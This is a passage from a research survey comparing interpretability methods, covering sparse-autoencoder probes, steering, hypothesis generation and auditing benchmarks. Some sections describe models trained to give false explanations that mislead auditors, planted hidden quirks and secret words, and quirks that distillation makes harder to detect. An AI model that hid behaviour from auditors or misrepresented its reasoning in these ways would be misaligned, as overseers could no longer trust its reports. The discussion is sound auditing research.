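The probes described so far read raw activations. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and the Japanese technology company Rakuten built a detector that reads SAE latents instead. It finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents so that Rakuten can remove them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) calls this the first known business use of SAEs for such a safeguard. Employees of the two companies wrote the paper, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

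Privacy rules kept the team from training on real customers' data, so it trained the detectors on messages written by language models, in English and Japanese. It then tested the detectors on real messages that differed in length, format and the kinds of personal data they contained.

The detector runs Llama 3.1 8B as a sidecar on 128-token sections. An SAE with 32,768 latents encodes each token's activation, and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) uses this encoding to label the token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none.

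Goodfire compared this detector with probes on raw activations, attention probes, and DeBERTa, a smaller language model that it fine-tuned on the same synthetic messages. Goodfire mainly reports recall, the share of personal details that a detector finds. A detail counts as an exact match if the detector identifies the right start and end, and as a partial match if it flags at least half of the tokens.

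The SAE probe lost less accuracy than the raw-activation probes when moved from synthetic to real messages, and had better recall on the real ones. The attention probes came closer to the SAE probe but did not match it. DeBERTa equalled the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. Partial matches matter a lot here because missing an address entirely is usually worse than getting its boundaries wrong.

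Goodfire also asked Llama 3.1 8B directly to find the personal data. It measured F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged items that really are personal data:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The SAE probe scored 96% and the prompted model 51%. Goodfire doesn't say which of its test sets these figures come from. It takes the gap as evidence that activations can contain information that's hard to get by prompting.

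The gap between the probe and the prompted model is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the probe was trained on labelled examples. The SAE also seems to have been fitted to the base version of Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions. If Goodfire prompted that version too, as its phrase "the exact same model" suggests, a poor score is unsurprising. DeBERTa is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same examples as the probe, and its result shows that a small model can do this task from the text alone.

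The claim about cost has the same problem. The SAE probe was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, at similar accuracy. But fine-tuned DeBERTa should be cheaper still, because it is considerably smaller than the sidecar.

Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. It argues that probes let a company add new detectors to a sidecar it already runs, at almost no extra cost and without affecting the old ones. This could matter to a company with dozens of privacy rules, but the experiment tested only one task.

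### Why other SAE probes did worse

Most earlier comparisons favoured probes on raw activations. Tillman and Mossing cite two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Across many datasets, SAE probes rarely beat the best alternative, and they generalised worse to new kinds of data. Tillman and Mossing got somewhat better results with SAEs. Taking each latent's highest value across the whole passage helped SAE probes but not raw-activation probes. Even so, their SAE probes generalised worse than raw-activation probes in two of four tests.

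Goodfire offers four explanations for its different result:

- The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies.
- Its SAE had only eight times as many latents as the activation had entries, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. A larger SAE may split one concept over many latents, which makes it harder to learn from few examples.
- Its detector labels single tokens, while the earlier probes classified whole prompts.
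- Many of the messages are in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

Goodfire's own experiments fit the last explanation best. On synthetic messages, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English. The Japanese test used an SAE with the larger ratio of 32, so SAE probes can win without a small SAE. However, that test also used a different version of Llama, and SAE probes did better even in English when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some training examples.

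The choice of classifier may also have contributed. Decision trees examine one number at a time, which suits SAE latents, since each often stands for one concept, but not raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many entries. Logistic regression handles concepts spread this way well, but Goodfire found that another tree-based method worked better on the raw activations. The attention probes can also combine many entries, yet they too performed worse, so the classifier is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

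*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) claims a stronger result, that simple classifiers trained on SAE features outperformed fine-tuned models at finding security flaws in Java code. A fine-tuned model's performance depends heavily on its training data and settings, so this claim needs independent tests against a well-tuned baseline.

### Sieve and code without regular expressions

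The company Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. It wanted tests without regular expressions, a notation for matching patterns in text, but the models kept using them. In *Sieve*, a post for Tilde Research, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) claimed that SAEs beat the baselines on this task. They trained SAEs on three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. Training took only about nine hours on one A100 chip.

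Their method detects when SAE latents for regular expressions become active and steers the model away from them. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks wrote that if the result was true, it was the first known use of SAEs on a real-world problem. Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. The prompts were so long that fixing one mistake led the model to make others. Steering with directions from supervised probes did worse than steering with the SAE latents.

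Marks thought good training data for the probes could probably be found, and he saw about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their data. He also guessed that larger models would follow the long instructions without help.

A simpler rival is to check the finished code. A short program can recognise most regular expressions, since Python code normally has to import a module to use them, and the system can throw away any test that contains one and generate another. If each attempt breaks a rule with probability p, and there are k independent rules, the expected number of attempts is

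1 / (1 − p)ᵏ

If the model breaks a single rule 20% of the time, filtering takes 1.25 attempts on average. With ten such rules it takes 9.3, so filtering takes a lot of compute when there are many rules or the model breaks them often. In the discussion of Marks's post, Adam Karvonen called filtering a strong baseline that his team hadn't considered, and expected it to do well. He also said that Benchify hadn't put the SAE system into production.

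Constrained decoding avoids the repeated attempts. Before the model picks each token, the system sets the probability of any token that would complete a forbidden pattern to zero:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s) for each allowed token t, where the sum covers all allowed tokens s

Blocking the import of Python's regular-expression module would stop most violations early. Karvonen pointed out that by the time the model writes a regular expression, it may have skipped the variables and imports that another solution needs, which makes late corrections difficult. Constrained decoding can produce broken code for the same reason, so a fair test would measure both whether the fuzz tests still work and whether they obey the rule.

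Neither rival method needs the model's activations, and both target a property that a program can check exactly. Unless a test shows that they damage the code or require too many resources, Sieve does not meet the third premise, that no untested rival would match the method. SAE steering would have a better chance on a rule that no simple program can check, such as keeping a particular tone.

### Whether the gains need readable features

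The fourth premise requires the gain to come from what interpretability contributes to the method. For the Gemini and high-stakes probes, interpretability contributes only access to activations, and the best Gemini probes pass these through a small neural network that would itself be hard to interpret. Fine-tuned classifiers can reach similar accuracy from text, so using activations mainly reduces the compute needed.

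Sieve does depend on readable features, because someone has to recognise the latents for regular expressions before the system can suppress them. The Rakuten detector is an intermediate case, because its classifier uses the SAE's latents but learns from labels which ones matter, without anyone reading them. Goodfire reports that the latents the classifier relies on are easy to interpret and suggests that people could use them to check for spurious cues, but it hasn't yet published those results.

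The SAE may have helped only because it had learned from a large amount of unlabelled English and Japanese text. To test this, Goodfire could train a second network on the same text to compress and rebuild activations, without making its features sparse or readable, and give those features to the same classifiers. If the resulting detector did equally well on real messages, the gain would have come from the extra training rather than from interpretable features.

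## Finding explanations that nobody specified in advance

Rakuten's engineers knew they were looking for names and addresses, so they could collect labelled examples. A publisher who wonders why some headlines attract more clicks can't do this, because nobody has identified which property of a headline matters. The publisher needs a method that discovers that property. Marks saw the ability to expose cues nobody has noticed as an advantage of SHIFT, but the experiment with the biographies didn't test it.

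Interpretability methods have a much better record of finding explanations that nobody specified in advance for datasets than for models' decisions. Explaining a dataset means finding what distinguishes some of its texts from others, for example that headlines about surprising events get more clicks. That explanation is about headlines and readers, and a neural network only helps with reading the text. Explaining a model's decision means finding what led that particular model to its answer.

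### How HypotheSAEs works

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method for explaining datasets called HypotheSAEs. It starts from a collection of texts, each with an outcome y, such as a restaurant review's star rating or the party of the politician who gave a speech. The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train an SAE on these vectors. About a thousand latents are enough, because the SAE has to cover only one dataset.
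2. A regression selects the latents that predict the outcome. If Z is a table with a row for each text and a column for each latent, the regression finds the weights β that minimise (1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ Σ|βⱼ|. The second term pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The researchers adjust λ until the number of remaining latents equals the number of hypotheses they want.
3. GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and describes the difference. It does this three times. GPT-4o-mini checks each description on 200 texts, and the researchers keep the most accurate one.

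The final product is a list of descriptions, such as "asks a question directly to the reader". A description can predict the outcome worse than its latent does, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the description, and let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with the value 1 and texts with the value 0. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

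S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Z = 0), P(Ẑ = 0))

Precision is how often the latent is active when the text fits the description, and recall is how often the text fits when the latent is active. Suppose 60% of headlines with an active latent beat a rival headline, compared with 45% of the others, so S(Z) is 0.15. Suppose also that the latent is active on 10% of headlines and that 10% fit the description. If precision and recall are both 0.95, δ is about 0.06 and the description must separate the headlines by at least 0.09. If both are 0.8, δ is 0.22 and the formula doesn't guarantee any separation. Most of the real findings about headlines have separations of 0.08 to 0.16, so the evidence for them must come from tests on new headlines.

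### Topic models and language-model pipelines

Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others:

- BERTopic, a topic model, sorts the same embeddings into clusters. The same kind of regression then selects clusters, and a language model names them.
- NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome through a narrow layer, has a language model describe each unit in that layer, and revises the descriptions over ten rounds.
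- HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses, then asks for new ones based on the examples that the old ones got wrong.

Two of the tests have known answers. The researchers took Wikipedia articles and bills from the US Congress, chose 5 or 15 of the categories they fall into, such as episodes of *The Simpsons*, and set the outcome to 1 for texts in any chosen category. They then tested how well each method recovered those categories. The F1 score measures how closely the texts that fit a hypothesis match the texts in the true category.

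The other tests use real outcomes: which of two headlines got more clicks, the star ratings of Yelp restaurant reviews, and the party of speakers in Congress. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were significant on new texts in a regression that included all 20, after correction for multiple tests. The last two columns give the time and cost on the congressional speeches.

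| Method | F1, Wikipedia, 5 | F1, Wikipedia, 15 | F1, bills | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 3 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 905 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 575 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. The paper's claimed gain of at least 0.06 in F1 matches the average lead over BERTopic. On the bills, the lead was only 0.02, and GPT-4o judged BERTopic's descriptions to be closer to the true categories.

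The two language-model pipelines had less training data than HypotheSAEs on some tasks. They need a language model to check every training text, so the researchers limited them to 20,000 examples, while HypotheSAEs used 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. This difference can't explain the result on headlines, where every method had the full training set and HypotheSAEs had its largest lead.

A count of significant findings also includes some that few people would call discoveries. In the speeches, from 2005 to 2007, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign that the speaker was a Republican. Republicans held the majority and ran the proceedings, so the phrase is probably weak evidence of their views. On Yelp, several of HypotheSAEs' findings were versions of the same complaint, that staff were rude. HypoGeniC predicted the ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but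 partly with hypotheses that restate the rating, such as disappointment with the whole experience.

Researchers can deal with a known distraction by changing the regression. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the second step so that the choice of latents accounts for variables the researcher names. For the speeches, one such variable could record whether the speaker was managing procedure.

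Word counts are the oldest baseline, and they did worse than HypotheSAEs on the speeches. Economists had published 300 phrases that mark a speaker's party, and counts of these phrases predicted party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 stayed significant when the phrase counts were included. A stronger word-count baseline would select words by regression on the same speeches and have GPT-4o turn them into hypotheses.

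The comparison with BERTopic shows more clearly than most where the gain comes from. Both methods used the same embeddings and language models, and a regression to choose what to keep, so the main difference is the features. BERTopic gives each text one topic, whereas an SAE can mark the same headline as a question, a story about a woman and a mention of a video. This matters most for headlines, where tone and style affect clicks, and the score there was 15 to 1. The win on datasets therefore satisfies the fourth premise better than most of the wins so far, although it shows only that sparse features describe texts well and doesn't explain how the embedding model works.

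### Comparing two collections of texts

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) used SAEs to find differences between collections of text, such as different chatbots' responses to the same prompts. The researchers ran each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text. An SAE with about 65,000 latents encoded the reader's activations at one layer, and the researchers kept each latent's highest value across the tokens of each text.

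To find what is distinctive about one chatbot, the method computes the share of its responses that activate each latent and subtracts the highest share for that latent among the other chatbots. A language model relabels the 200 latents with the largest differences and summarises them in at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then checks every response against each hypothesis. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 percentage points more often than the nine other models it was compared with.

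The rival methods gave a language model pairs of responses to the same prompt, asked for differences, and summarised or clustered them. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the rival methods cost two to eight times as much. The SAE saved the most when comparing many chatbots, because the encoded texts can be reused for each new comparison. Its hypotheses were also more reliable in these comparisons, but the methods did about equally well when there were only two collections.

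The same encoded texts can reveal properties that occur together unexpectedly. For latents i and j, the researchers compute

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

where p is the share of texts that activate a latent, or both. If 5 texts in 1,000 are in Croatian and the same 5 are full of emojis, the score is log 200 / log 200 = 1, the maximum. Unrelated properties score 0. The researchers discard pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those correlations are obvious.

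In one test, researchers hid ten texts with planted correlations, including emojis in Croatian text, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the correlations. A language model given all 1,000 texts at once found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts.

In a real dataset used to train the chatbot Tulu-3, the SAE method found a correlation between prompts about mathematics and responses about hope, many of which contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then found that Tulu-3 had learned to write this sentence, especially for multi-part problems that mention a character, and sometimes for programming questions. Their language-model baseline had missed the correlation. But a program that lists frequently repeated sentences would probably have found it, so this example is weaker evidence for SAEs than the planted correlations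 are.

### Whether longer contexts close the gap

These results may understate what a language model can now do alone. HypotheSAEs was compared with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, and Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Movva and colleagues say that language models need help partly because they can consider only a few examples at a time, but newer models can read far more text in one prompt and reason about it for longer.

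A longer context helps with proposing hypotheses but doesn't reduce the work of checking them on every text. Checking 20 hypotheses on 114,000 speeches takes 2.28 million judgements. HypotheSAEs needs only 12,000 (20 × 3 × 200), because the SAE has already done the search and the language model only checks descriptions.

A better-designed pipeline could avoid most of that cost. A current model could read a few thousand speeches, propose 100 hypotheses and test each on 200 other speeches, which takes 20,000 judgements. It could also write its own programs to count phrases or run regressions. Such a pipeline would probably close much of the gap for patterns that appear in at least a few percent of texts. A pattern in one text out of 1,000 is harder, because 200 random texts would usually contain no example of it. The test with the planted correlations supports this distinction, since the language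 model missed rare patterns even with every text in its context.

SAEs are therefore most likely to keep their advantage on very large collections, on rare patterns, and when people compare the same texts in many ways. A new comparison should give a current language model the same budget and let it choose its own sample and tools.

### Finding which facts decide a model's answer

Explanations of a model's decisions are harder to test because the true cause is usually unknown. Zhong and colleagues' Pando benchmark avoids this problem by using models trained on known rules. Gradients and relevance patching were the only internal methods that reliably improved an auditor's predictions, and even relevance patching was only slightly better than the tree-voting program.

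The benchmark also measures how well the auditor identifies the facts in the rule, which is closer to discovering what matters. The table gives F1 scores in percent, with a margin of error of about three to four points.

| Added to the ten examples | No training in explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| The model's own explanation | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
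| SAE latents | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Gradients | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Relevance patching | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Vote among decision trees (no language model) | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Relevance patching beat the tree-voting program, a good black-box baseline, by about ten points on models that were not trained to explain and by five where the explanations were false. On this measure, its advantage over the program was smaller than its advantage over an auditor with only ten examples.

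Reading the models' own explanations can reverse the ranking. The researchers got these explanations by starting the model's response with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. Models with truthful training named the facts in their real rule, and reading their explanations beat every internal method. Models with false training gave reasons from a decoy rule that shared no facts with the real one. An auditor who read these reasons did worse than one who read none, and named decoy facts in 21.8% of cases, against 15.2% expected by chance. Gradients and relevance patching worked about equally well either way, because they don't depend on what the model writes about itself.

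Knowing which facts matter doesn't always lead to better predictions. When the rule used four facts, relevance patching beat the ten examples alone by 22.7 points at identifying those facts, but every method's predictions were only 57–61% accurate. A rule with four facts contains 15 separate tests, many with their own numerical thresholds, and ten examples aren't enough to work out the thresholds.

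The researchers also asked Claude Code, an AI programming agent, to improve the auditor. In about 25 hours, it tried 78 versions, including some based on SAEs and attention weights. The best version combined relevance patching with better prompts and automatic checks of candidate rules, but it was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching alone. Careless prompts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the weak results of the other internal methods.

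The task is still easier than open-ended discovery because every input lists the ten facts. The auditor chooses from that list, while a publisher or a safety team may not know what should be on it.

### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary chatbots

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code and stated in 26 of 30 responses that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The mistake came from the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

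The software, called CHIVE, finds such cases automatically. It collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A judge then rates how well the experiments support the explanation.

These experiments provide test questions for interpretability tools. Each question describes an edit and asks whether it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and no if it changed the rate by at most 15. The researchers removed the unclear cases in between, which left 1,294 questions about Gemma.

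A language model read a yes-or-no question and a conversation, then gave the probability that the answer was yes. In the baseline condition, it had nothing else to go on. In the other conditions, it could also use a tool up to five times. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. The SAE tool lists the most active latents at chosen tokens, with their labels. The table gives AUROC for three predictors.

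| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens made no improvement, and neither did an overnight search for better prompts.

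Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the natural-language descriptions. These usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included a causal claim linking the two for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of edits with an effect and 30% of those without one. Most of what the descriptions revealed was already visible in the conversation, and adding the hints to the baseline's predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

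Sometimes a description did help. Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the descriptions repeated that idea at every token. The predictor correctly concluded that the mistake came from a memorised association and would persist if the context changed. In another case, Gemma used the channel name "xqc" because it was the default setting of an unrelated tool, but the descriptions mentioned famous streamers and led the predictor to the wrong cause. Overall, the descriptions made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% when the edit had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% when it had one.

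The study tested only tools that read activations, not tools that use gradients. It also covered only behaviour that researchers could trace to a cause by editing the prompt, which favours a predictor that reads the prompt carefully. Karvonen and colleagues point out that people most want interpretability tools where no such edit exists, for example to learn whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. The tools might do better in those cases, but that would be hard to check.

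Some researchers argue that interpretability tools are better for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. For every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. There were only four cases, and the descriptions may have contained hints because they were written by people who already knew the causes. The result still shows that a fair test of a tool's suggestions needs to compare them with a language model's guesses.

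Models can also learn to predict their own behaviour. After training on the results of thousands of such edits, two Qwen models predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did. They didn't seem to gain this ability by inspecting themselves, because Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted that model's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B itself did. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results, and the explanations often contained confident but wrong claims that misled strong predictors. Developers therefore can't assume that training will produce truthful explanations like the ones that worked so well in Pando.

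### How the test model was made

Activation tools have done much better on models with planted behaviour, such as a model trained to hide a secret word. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether those successes depend on how researchers train the models. They made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

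The researchers used seven training methods. Three train a finished chatbot on example conversations, documents that describe the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers. Three more do the same with unrelated text mixed in. The last puts the quirk into the answer pairs from the chatbot's original training, which is closer to how an accidental behaviour might arise. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so a tool's success shouldn't depend on how obvious the behaviour was.

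Success still varied widely. An investigator that used activation oracles and didn't know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% in models with the more realistic training. The ranking of the other training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Mixing in unrelated text, which earlier work had found to hide quirks, lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

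Distillation, in which a second model learns the quirk by imitating the first model's responses, also made quirks harder to find. The average success rate fell to 16.3%, and to 5.6% when the first model had learned from answer pairs. One possible reason is that direct training uses unnatural text, which leaves traces in the activations. The second model sees only the first model's ordinary responses, so it may not pick up these traces.

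The strongest results also depended on having a copy of the model from before the quirk was trained in. Subtracting the copy's activations removes most of what the two models share, so the quirk stands out. An auditor of a commercial chatbot usually has no copy without the unwanted behaviour. The models tested have only about a billion weights, so larger ones could give different results.

These findings also limit what Pando can show. Its 720 models have different rules, but all come from the same small Gemma model and fine-tuning method. Using many models reduces the risk that the results depend on a lucky choice of rule, but the training method could still happen to suit gradients or hide information from SAEs. Szablewski and colleagues didn't test relevance patching, so it is unknown whether it would still lead under other kinds of training.

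### Why the results differ

An explanation needs both a concept and evidence that the concept affects the outcome. SAE latents and descriptions of activations mainly provide concepts. HypotheSAEs uses a regression over thousands of labelled texts to connect concepts to the outcome, so its latents only have to supply good candidates. Karvonen and colleagues' predictor had a single conversation and no such regression, and the tools rarely supplied the connection.

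Gradients provide some of it directly. If f(x) is the model's score for "yes" on input x, and d is a small change to the input, then

f(x + d) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · d

The gradient ∇f(x) thus estimates what an edit to the input would do. This explains why gradients could identify the deciding facts in Pando while the logit lens mostly picked up the subject matter. It also suggests a strong rival method, which is to change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changes. Anyone who can compute gradients can normally run the model and do this, but Pando rules it out by fixing the inputs. Karvonen and colleagues exclude edits from their test because an edit would reveal the answer, but they use edits to find the explanations in the first place, which costs about $2 per case and doesn't involve reading any activations.

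Planted quirks differ because the tool may not need to find a connection. A model's secret word can be present in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor only has to notice it. In the randomNum example, the cause was in the prompt, and the hard part was recognising it among everything else there. Success on secret words is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary mistakes.

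Researchers could use SAEs' strength in analyzing datasets to study models. They could collect thousands of code questions, record which ones a chatbot gets wrong, and run HypotheSAEs with the mistakes as the outcome to explain. They could then edit the prompts to find out which of the suggested causes are real. The fair baseline would be a current language model given the same records, budget and number of edits.
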